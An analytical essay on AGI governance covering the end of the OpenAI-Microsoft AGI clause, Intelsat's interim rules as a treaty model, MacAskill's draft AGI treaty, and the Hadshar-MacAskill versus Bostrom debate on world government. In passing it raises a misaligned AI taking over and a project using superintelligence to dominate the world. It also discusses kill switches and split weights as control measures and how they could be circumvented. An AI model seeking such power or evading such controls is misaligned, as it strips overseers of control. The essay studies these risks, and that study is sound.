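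The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so OpenAI kept the sole right to start the process. OpenAI also had a reason to do so, because verification would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft. But Microsoft would now keep its licence to the models through 2032 even if the panel confirmed the declaration. The licence was probably a bigger win for Microsoft than the panel, which Fortune calls a win for the company.

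The companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, and in a joint podcast Altman and Nadella showed that they had no shared definition of AGI, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026), but they still did not publish the definition.

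### Fixed dates instead

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that included neither. The table compares these with the October terms. The API is the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
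| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 at the latest | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Not in the announcement | None |
| Cloud services | Azure alone hosts the API until AGI | Azure normally gets products first, but OpenAI can sell through any cloud |

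In April the companies did not use the term AGI, but wrote that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, a software developer, reads this as the end of the clause. His reading is almost certainly right for the payments and the licence. It is unclear whether AGI still affects the rights to research methods, because the companies said nothing about those rights and have not published the contract.

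OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft early. In return, it got a cap on the total and the freedom to sell through Amazon and other cloud providers. Microsoft lost its exclusive position, but it no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, and it will collect its own share through 2030 even if OpenAI builds AGI before then. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that Microsoft's share stays at 20% and that neither company has disclosed the cap.

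The current version of OpenAI's web page *Our structure* also omits the earlier statement that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit. OpenAI stresses there that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and appoints its directors. Public officials had some influence on the 2025 restructuring, since OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Even so, a promise about who would govern AGI ended through a series of commercial amendments, the last of which the companies presented as a simplification. This is an example of gradual drift, although the clause was meant to create a decisive moment.

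### Why the trigger did not last

The definition was vague from the start, but this did little harm while AGI seemed remote. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes some of the problems an arbiter would have faced. It is hard to show that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work before anyone has deployed it, and laws or ethical concerns may slow deployment. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to define. Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Nadella, by contrast, had proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real benchmark, which Reuters calls improbable.

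OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, which made Microsoft's 20% share worth more than $4 billion a year. If a panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, those payments would have ended while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The companies could have kept refining the definition of AGI. But the clause was more useful to OpenAI as a threat than as a right it might one day use, and OpenAI gave up that threat in exchange for Microsoft's consent to the restructuring. The clause's vagueness gave both sides a reason to want it gone, and they could remove it because they were free to amend the contract at any time. The clause had its greatest effect during the bargaining of 2025, when AGI was still in the future. The board never declared AGI, so anyone who waited for that declaration before trying to influence who would control OpenAI's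 AGI would have missed the bargaining.

Other industries have dealt with vague triggers by choosing cruder ones. Catastrophe bonds pay out to insurers after disasters, and one with unclear terms led to a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Issuers have since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular location. Buyers of biotech companies often promise extra payments if the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. OpenAI has set a similar trigger for its own foundation, which will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

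Amazon must invest the remaining $35 billion of its deal with OpenAI if OpenAI files to go public or if a second event occurs, and the obligation expires at the end of 2028. GeekWire reports that the companies blacked out the definition of the second event in the public filing. The Information reported that the money could depend on AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI is not "doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire takes as a sign that the Amazon deal has no AGI clause. But his statement doesn't rule out a clause that requires Amazon to invest when OpenAI reaches AGI, since the deal wouldn't stop at that point.

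### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and people immediately started arguing about whether it was AGI. Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it is, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

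Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have put this question to the panel, with billions of dollars a year depending on the answer. The panel would have had to choose between two scores that differ by 37 points and decide what either shows about economically valuable work. After April, none of the terms the companies have announced depended on the answer.

### What carries over to a treaty

A contract between two companies is limited evidence about treaties. Two companies can amend their agreement privately in a few weeks, whereas a treaty with a hundred members is slow to change. A government may also suffer politically for abandoning a public promise. But the AI agreements being discussed would mostly have few members. MIRI's draft begins with the US and China, who could renegotiate almost as easily as OpenAI and Microsoft did. MacAskill's trigger begins as an American commitment,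 which the US could drop without anyone else's consent.

The incentives would also be different, and probably worse. OpenAI had the best information about its models and a financial reason to declare AGI early, so Microsoft wanted outsiders to check. A country that leads in AI would also have the best information, but if reaching AGI required it to pause, it would have a reason not to declare it. A panel that can only verify declarations couldn't act if the government never made one, so it would need access to the models and the power to start its own assessment.

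OpenAI's charter contains a second trigger. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise is weak because nobody else is party to it. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the commitment.

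Some public triggers do work. The Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970 lets jobless workers in a US state get up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when the insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers claiming benefits, averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Officials count the claims anyway to pay them, so nobody has to declare a recession.

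Even this trigger had to be revised. As a smaller share of unemployed people claimed benefits, the insured rate became a poorer guide to unemployment, and in 1992 Congress allowed states to use the total unemployment rate as an alternative. MIRI's limits on training computation would also need revising as algorithms improve. Congress could correct its threshold between recessions, but the people who set a threshold for AGI may not get a second chance, so they would need to review it before it matters. Even OpenAI and Microsoft could agree on a fixed date for that review without deciding what AGI is.

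## Intelsat, 1964-1973: provisional rules with a duty to replace them

In 1964 a group of governments founded Intelsat, which owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites, under an interim agreement that gave the United States a majority of the votes. The agreement also set a date for reviewing these rules and obliged the members to negotiate permanent ones. Under the permanent rules, which came into force in February 1973, the US lost its majority and an American company began to lose its job as manager. Strong countries don't often sign away control of an important technology, so it is worth asking why the US did and whether its reasons would hold for AGI.

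### A deal made in a hurry

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first man in 1961, but the US was ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success in space. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) adds that his government wanted to win over developing countries by offering them satellite links, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that would mainly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) to build a global system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

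The Americans and Europeans met in Rome in February 1964. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years, while the US had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. The department expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation, possibly as a condition of letting Comsat manage the interim one. Comsat wanted to bargain with each country separately, but the Europeans refused. They wrote in March that they were "determined to negotiate in common", according to other State Department papers from that spring.

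The interim agreement opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964, six months after the Rome meeting. It gave the US control during the years when the main technical choices would come up, and promised the Europeans new talks at a time when they expected to be stronger. The arrangements were also interim because, according to COMSAT News (1969), the technology was developing so fast and nobody could foresee everything that would matter. But Comsat had made one choice before the agreement by ordering Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite.

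### Who could block what

Each member had a quota, which set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original quotas. The US had 61.0%, Western Europe had 30.5%, including 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%. The quotas followed estimates of international telephone traffic, and the US raised its own by also counting domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii.

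Later members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The US share could therefore never fall below 83% of 61.0, which is about 50.6%. (MacAskill and Hadshar give the original share as 60.1%, but this is probably a slip, because 83% of that is less than half and they too describe a guaranteed American majority, of at least 50.5%.)

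Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the US could decide them alone if members with another 8.5 points attended. On fourteen important matters it needed the agreement of members with a further 12.5 points. For four of these (the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches), the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not decided within 60 days, but only for work on the first global system.

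To sign a large satellite contract in 1965, the US would have needed 73.5 points under the original quotas in the first 60 days and 69.5 after that.

| Members in favour | Points | In the first 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| US and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| US, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| US, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
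| US, Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy and Switzerland | 73.7 | Passes | Passes |
| Every member except the US | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

No coalition could pass anything against the US. A united Europe could delay the contract for 60 days, but Italy and Switzerland could together end the delay by changing sides. After 60 days, the US could go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan, whose combined quota exactly matched the lower requirement. The US had insisted on bringing those three into the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans. If any of them refused, the US needed European votes, and Britain's quota alone was a tenth of a point below the requirement.

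Europe had more power over the other ten matters, such as the charge for using the satellites. It could block them indefinitely because the 12.5-point requirement never fell. New members would gradually weaken this power, since with their full 17 points they could supply all the extra votes the US needed. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The voting rules probably mattered mainly because members could predict how a vote would end.

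### A duty to negotiate

Article IX of the interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the US to convene a conference within three months of the report. Members would aim to have the new rules in force by 1 January 1970. These rules had to protect members' investments, admit any country that belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, and give every party a chance to help set general policy.

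This duty required negotiation but not agreement. The committee even had to consider making the interim rules permanent. Under Article XV, those rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so any delay left the American majority in place. MacAskill and Hadshar report that US negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

The committee delivered its report in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the US delegation from the end of 1969, recalls that its first chairman, Leonard Marks, hoped to finish in a single meeting. President Nixon expected the talks to end that year, but they took 27 months. Intelsat had grown to 69 members by then, and most wanted an international organisation in place of one that the US dominated.

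A preparatory committee spent 1969 narrowing down the rival proposals. At the second conference, in early 1970, Japan and Australia offered a package of compromises, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. A smaller package settled the last disputes in the spring of 1971. The US had brought in Japan and Australia, among others, to strengthen its side, and their compromise became the basis for the rules under which the US lost its majority.

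The negotiators also had to decide what would happen if some members refused to sign. The day before the conference opened, English circulated a draft concluding that the new arrangements could take effect without every existing member, as long as any that stayed out received a fair financial settlement (English, 1969, *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*). The framers of the US Constitution had also done without unanimity, but they overrode the existing rule, whereas Intelsat's lawyers looked for a basis in international law and the interim agreement. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the new rules took effect on 12 February 1973.

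### What the US gave up

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) replaced the interim committee with a board of about twenty governors. Votes still depended on how much each member used the system, but no governor could cast more than 40%. Substantive decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, however few votes they had. The US could always block the first route, because the other governors had only 60% of the votes. But on a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule it by the second route. To be sure of stopping a decision, the US now needed three allies, whereas before it had needed none.

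Comsat kept the technical management for another six years, until February 1979, under a contract with Intelsat. A director general and an international staff would then take over, but they had to contract out technical work "to the maximum extent practicable". Washburn remembers this requirement as hard to settle. It gave Comsat a good chance of continuing to do much of the work as a contractor.

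The US had arrived wanting to keep the ban on regional systems, but Article XIV let a group of countries set one up after consulting Intelsat's Assembly, where each government had one vote. The Assembly would consider whether the new system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm, but its findings were only recommendations. Delegates argued for weeks about regional systems, including whether to punish members who ignored these recommendations, and in the end provided for no sanctions.

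They also disagreed about what counted as a negative finding. According to a US State Department document, the Americans held that a proposal failed unless two-thirds of the Assembly supported it, while on another reading it failed only if two-thirds rejected it. The answer affected what the US would do if Europeans, who had no suitable rocket of their own until Ariane in 1979, asked it to launch a satellite.

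In the 1980s, the lack of sanctions suited the US. When Washburn was interviewed in 1985, the Federal Communications Commission had just approved private American competitors to Intelsat. He pointed out that the US could license them even if the Assembly objected, although he thought this would amount to thumbing its nose at nearly every other country.

### Why the US kept its promise

The US signed the agreement that replaced the provisional rules, although it could have stalled. It still controlled the rockets, and a 1965 presidential directive had prohibited American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. The US missed the target date by three years and kept its majority throughout, which may have been part of the appeal of long talks.

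One reason the US government accepted less influence later is that it already had most of what it wanted. AT&T's plan used medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so the system would have needed many more of them and much more expensive ground stations. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, because they could serve poor countries and mobile military units cheaply. It got them, and Intelsat reached all the inhabited continents in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that the US was willing to trade later influence for speed and early influence because the choice of satellite was the decision it cared about most.

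The US share of the traffic was going to fall. Washburn says Comsat's managers knew American use would keep growing, but more slowly than everyone else's. A majority based on use would therefore have eroded, and only the guaranteed minimum protected it. The US also wanted Intelsat partly to win friends, and it would have lost much of that benefit by refusing dozens of members what it had promised them. The system also depended on other governments building or allowing ground stations.

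Washburn also credits Comsat's "progressive management," but he had negotiated the deal and was defending it fourteen years later, so his praise deserves some skepticism. He remembers that Comsat's chairman, General James McCormick, seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat. The falling share and the early successes explain more, and they would probably have persuaded a less progressive management too.

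The renegotiation kept the geostationary design, voting by use, the headquarters in Washington and the stated aim of a single global system. That aim remained mostly a formal commitment. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. Anyone who wanted to influence which satellites the world used had to do so by the mid-1960s, several years before the conference that wrote the permanent rules.

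### MacAskill's draft for an AGI project

MacAskill and Hadshar use this history to argue that governments could quickly set up a joint project to build AGI if they started with a few allies and an interim agreement. Interim rules help because they let the founders postpone their worst disagreements. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat should be considered alongside the more familiar models of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the physics laboratory CERN, but they don't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable.

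Another argument for interim rules is that AI could help later negotiators write better ones. MacAskill makes this argument for his global convention, not in the work on Intelsat. The satellite case can't test it, because the negotiators of 1969 had five years of experience with the system but no better tools for thinking about it. With AGI, one party might control the systems that give the best advice, which would make their help much less useful to everyone else.

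In January 2026 MacAskill turned the model into a draft treaty, which appears as an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He says the draft is almost certainly wrong in its details. The founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, chosen because they already share intelligence or because the chip industry depends on them. Other countries could join later. MacAskill would encourage China to join, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

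The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only if the project approved and inspectors could check that the model would not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. MIRI's draft would ban training altogether above a limit a thousand times lower. Countries that stayed out but respected the project's limit would receive part of the profits and access to some models. Members would end all AI-related trade with countries that neither joined nor respected the limit.

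The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that kept to the rules would share 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a majority of the votes, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, when to release a model and what principles to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes.

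That protects the other members less than it seems to. If every share carried a vote, the US and the other founders would hold 67%, just over two-thirds. But companies get no votes for their shares. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares dropped out of the count, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions by itself. MacAskill's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries. The draft treaty omits that condition and should restore it.

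MacAskill describes the treaty as interim. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. An expert committee would settle any doubt about when AGI had arrived. Unlike the draft, the 1964 agreement also specified who would write the report and who would call the conference.

### If the leader grows stronger

In 1964 all the negotiators expected American dominance to decline. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the US may be less willing to accept such a deal if its dominance is going to increase. This is the main objection to using Intelsat as a model, and it seems to me a justified one. A country that controlled AGI under interim rules might soon need nothing from its partners. If the interim rules also stayed in force until everyone agreed on new ones, as Intelsat's did, the country could keep its position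 by letting the talks drag on. The problem would be worse if the first AGI project turned into a world government, as some writers think it could.

MacAskill would give the partners physical control over part of the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches to shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures would make it much harder for the US to seize the project suddenly. They are less reassuring over five years, because American engineers could look for ways around switches in buildings on American soil, and the weights have to be decrypted, at least inside the chips, whenever the model runs. MacAskill qualifies the plan for the weights with "if technically feasible".

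He also wants to forbid the project from training an AI that is loyal to a single country or person. If this worked, it might be the best protection, since a government would find it hard to use an AGI against its partners when the AGI refused to help. But the partners would need their own way to check the training, and they would have to rely on it heavily.

The timing of the renegotiation would be easier to improve. The US depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for advanced chips, which gives its allies bargaining power now, but MacAskill and Hadshar point out that this could end once the US has enough chips to build AGI. The allies' bargaining power may therefore peak early, as that of the US did after 1964, which suggests that they should insist on the most important terms in the interim agreement and leave only lesser matters for later. At the speed MacAskill and Moorhouse describe,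 a review up to five years after AGI could come after about fifty years' worth of technological progress. A review on a fixed date before AGI would take place while the allies still had some bargaining power.

The interim rules could also expire. If the project's permission to train and run its most capable models ended on the review date unless members had agreed on new rules, the leader would no longer benefit from delay. The leader could still ignore the deadline, and MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage. But it would have to break the treaty openly, on a date its officials and engineers had known for years, and some of them might refuse to go along.

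## The first AGI project: a de facto government or an ordinary company

A country that could ignore its partners after AGI might also be able to ignore everyone else. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, with the power to decide for everyone, even though nobody had set it up as a government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather leave AGI with companies and let people worldwide buy shares in them. The two views lead to nearly opposite advice about who should own the project.

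### How a project could turn into a government

Anyone who builds AGI has to decide what principles it will follow and whose instructions it will obey. Developers already set out these decisions for their models in documents called constitutions or model specifications. No document covers every case, so someone needs the final authority to interpret it when it is unclear, and the power to change it. The most obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and, by default, the systems the project builds later. This assumes that developers can align AGI. If they can't, a misaligned AI may take over instead, which is another outcome on Hadshar and MacAskill's list.

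The other premise is that an intelligence explosion would quickly take the project from AGI to superintelligence. The project would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to let it dominate the world completely if it chose to. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other militaries without bloodshed or stop rivals from building superintelligence. Hadshar and MacAskill admit that these examples are speculative. Unless other countries or companies acted quickly, the project would decide what happened next. It might choose to give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders.

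This would be very rapid drift. Board members who had joined to approve budgets and product releases would be deciding whether other countries could keep their armies. The decisive choice, whom the AGI obeys, might have seemed like a technical detail of training when they made it.

The project's power would depend on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Faster progress gives rivals less time to react, and progress that lasts longer produces more capable systems. Concentration is the extent to which the project can keep improving its AI without outsiders, such as chip suppliers, who could otherwise stop it by refusing to deal with it. Hadshar and MacAskill think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they claim only that the evidence can't rule out the extreme version.

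The kind of organisation matters too.

| Who builds AGI | Who could stop it from becoming a world government |
|---|---|
| A private company | Its own government, which can monitor the company and take it over |
| One government | Other countries, which could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to get the model weights |
| Several governments together | Fewer outsiders, since the members have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain |

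Hadshar and MacAskill think a private company is the least likely of the three kinds of project to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more hard power and can step in once the company is clearly becoming too strong. That protects the world from rule by the company, but the government would then have the AGI. They expect a government to intervene in any private project that came first, which would result in a state project set up in haste and without other countries.

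They prefer a project run by several governments, the kind outsiders would find hardest to stop. This is consistent because they ask which project would be best if it were going to end up governing the world. A reader who mainly wants to prevent a world government could use the same table to argue for companies.

### Members, votes and outsiders

Hadshar and MacAskill hold their recommendations weakly, and claim only that the prospect of a world government makes each one more attractive. They want several governments in the project so that the others can resist if one becomes more authoritarian. They would limit membership to democracies, at least at first, partly because they think the US would never give up enough power for a global democracy to run the project.

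They also argue that a global democracy would add little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is a gain of only one. Yet by this count, a company with 100,000 equal shareholders would already achieve five of the eight orders of magnitude, and Hadshar and MacAskill do not consider shareholders an acceptable government. The argument is also unlikely to reassure the billions of people outside the coalition.

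Their most controversial argument is that a global democracy might raise the risk of authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. Even in the countries most likely to join the project, 31% did.

Votes would be weighted by country, and the weights would then be fixed. One vote per country would give people in about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as much voting power each as Americans. With one vote per person, a country could vote itself into power after AGI by multiplying its population very quickly, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Fixed weights prevent this, but they go out of date as populations change. If two countries of 50 million people had ten votes each and one grew to 500 million, each of its citizens would have a tenth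 of the influence of a citizen of the other. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge this tension but don't resolve it.

They would make the whole arrangement interim, like Intelsat's. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty later. Otherwise, those countries might steal model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project. But a project with a decisive advantage could break any assurance, and the note doesn't explain what would make one credible. MacAskill's draft treaty comes closest to an answer by giving founding members kill switches, but these wouldn't protect countries outside the project.

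### Bostrom's case for companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while anyone in the world can invest in them. The government where a company is based would set safety rules and could block dangerous products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom calls this close to the status quo of June 2025, so the proposal is largely an argument against changes away from it, such as nationalisation.

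Bostrom's main argument for an ordinary company is that courts, investors and officials already understand property rights and have long protected them, whereas an institution designed for AGI would be untested. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a reason to defend the company. Multinationals that build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors for the same purpose. China and other rivals could buy shares too, so racing and sabotage would not be their only options. Bostrom doesn't expect this to make them give up their own AGI projects, but thinks it might make those projects a little less urgent.

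Bostrom illustrates the model with a hypothetical company, AGI Corp, with three classes of shares. All three earn profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties could receive class C shares. He says the numbers are illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread.

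Still, the numbers show how little a controlling group would need to own. Suppose AGI Corp has 10,000 shares.

| Class | Votes per share | Mix 1: shares | Mix 1: votes | Mix 2: shares | Mix 2: votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8,990 | 31.0% | 8,970 | 18.3% |
| B | 10 | 1,000 | 34.5% | 1,000 | 20.4% |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 34.5% | 30 | 61.3% |

In the first mix, no class has a majority of the votes, and ten class C shares carry as many votes as a thousand class B shares. With twenty more class C shares, the class C owners have firm control but still collect only 0.3% of the profits. Without class B, a thousandth of the shares would be enough for a majority. So we can infer almost nothing about who runs AGI Corp from whether millions of people own it. The people who decide how many class C shares exist, and who gets them, have most of the power.

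### Fairer than a state project?

Bostrom also argues that his model would be less unequal than a project owned by the US government. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a state project and nobody else had any, 4.2% of the world's people would hold everything, and the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 minus 0.042). The coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89. Stock ownership is somewhat more concentrated, and he estimates its coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92, though nobody has measured it precisely.

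He thinks this understates the advantage of companies, because governments in many countries would tax the profits and spend the money on people who own no shares. The assumption of equal influence also makes the state project look better than it should. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until Roosevelt died and he became president.

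But Bostrom is comparing his proposal with a purely American project, which Hadshar and MacAskill don't want either. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's draft treaty have about 760 million people, a little over 9% of the world. If their citizens had equal stakes, the same formula would give about 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range. His argument therefore counts against nationalisation but not against the multilateral project, which scores about the same as his own.

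It also says nothing about who deserves the money. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, writes in the comments on Bostrom's paper that he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to add to the danger from AI or appear to endorse the company. The model, he objects, would legitimise giving huge returns and extra influence to founders and early investors, who in his view have made the future more dangerous. (Those he was invited to join would have had no votes in any case, because the manager of a pooled fund would have held them.)

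Bostrom replies that a society shouldn't retroactively confiscate money from people who invested under its existing rules, but that governments could still tax the largest gains, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP. His objection to confiscation seems fair for people who have already invested, but it doesn't answer Dai's worry about incentives, because people still deciding whether to join the race will consider how much the winners keep. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, each co-founder held a little over $20 billion in shares, far below either threshold.

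### Shares or treaties

In a later version of the paper, Bostrom adds a legal argument against international projects. In 1943 and 1944 the US agreed to continue full cooperation with Britain on atomic energy after the war unless both sides decided to stop. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and the British had to develop the bomb again at great expense. Senate-ratified treaties are somewhat safer, but Congress can override them with a later statute, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts.

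The Fifth Amendment, by contrast, protects the property of foreigners as well as Americans, and foreign shareholders can sue. But presidents have used emergency laws to freeze or seize foreign assets, and Bostrom accepts that no legal framework could withstand extreme enough political pressure.

The Fifth Amendment also protects the value of property better than it protects control, because it lets the government take a company if it pays just compensation. A foreign government that had bought shares to have a say over AGI would be compensated for them but lose its say. Bostrom himself mentions the Black Hills, which the US guaranteed to the Sioux by treaty in 1868 and seized in the 1870s after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the tribe $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money ever since because they want the land.

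### What divides the two accounts

Hadshar and MacAskill object that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for political power. An AGI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. If it obeyed the company's governance rules instead, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or stop listening to them after AGI. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would run the world.

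Bostrom's defence is that the alternatives may never exist. As far as the public knew in 2025, no national government or international organisation ran a leading AGI project. A treaty organisation might take years to set up and be too slow to compete, and the people who now hold power might not agree to it. It would also have to keep secrets while employing staff from up to 200 countries. He points out that a 2024 UN report proposed little more than a scientific panel, training programmes and ways to coordinate. Events since have mostly supported him. By late 2026, governments had produced a one-page voluntary accord and an unwritten understanding between Washington and Beijing.

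The sharpest conflict is over whether a government should be able to seize the company. Hadshar and MacAskill think a company is unlikely to rule the world because its government can take it over. Bostrom wants to make a takeover as difficult and costly as possible. He suggests public pledges, data centres in several countries, rich and influential shareholders who would lobby against expropriation, and perhaps switches that would let foreign governments jointly shut down American data centres. If these protections worked, they would weaken the check that makes a company the safest of the three options.

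Bostrom would keep the government's power to regulate, and he hopes the company and the state could each restrain the other. This might work well while AI remained an ordinary, if very profitable, industry. But a government that could no longer threaten seizure would have fewer ways to respond if the company defied a safety order, and officials who owned shares would lose money by issuing one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 raises the question of how much power a state really has over a company it depends on.

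Much of the disagreement depends on timing. Bostrom intends his model for the period between today's systems and full superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink government altogether. Hadshar and MacAskill are worried about the end of that period. If it lasts a decade, shareholders, courts and regulators would have time to correct mistakes, and Bostrom's reliance on familiar institutions looks sensible. If it lasts a few months, the people running the leading company might decide what comes next. Bostrom accepts that the faster things move, the more depends on "the values and competence of the specific individuals who occupy key positions".

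### A constitution its author can rewrite

A company could try to restrain itself by writing down what its AI may and may not do. In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised constitution for its model, Claude, which tells it, among other things, to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic. A political economist who has worked on oversight systems at Meta argues in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that this document, though thoughtful, is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and could replace it at any time. Anthropic could also retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is right.

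The essay compares Anthropic with Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no institution that bound his successors to those beliefs. It contrasts his rule with three better arrangements. In the Roman Republic, consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each block the others. In England after 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and could credibly threaten to remove the king, which gave him reason to keep his promises and lenders reason to trust him. The American founders likewise tried to ensure that leaders would face consequences for abusing power, rather than rely on them to be good.

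On this account, words restrain powerful people only if someone else can act when those people ignore them. This bears directly on Hadshar and MacAskill's first premise. However good the principles in a model's constitution are, the group with the final say over the text controls the AGI. Likewise, the members of a treaty-based project would need the power to stop a leader who no longer followed the treaty.

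As a first step, the essay proposes an outside board of five to seven people with a contractual right to see Anthropic's safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after an employee petition. Anthropic could make its commitment conditional on OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepting an equivalent one.

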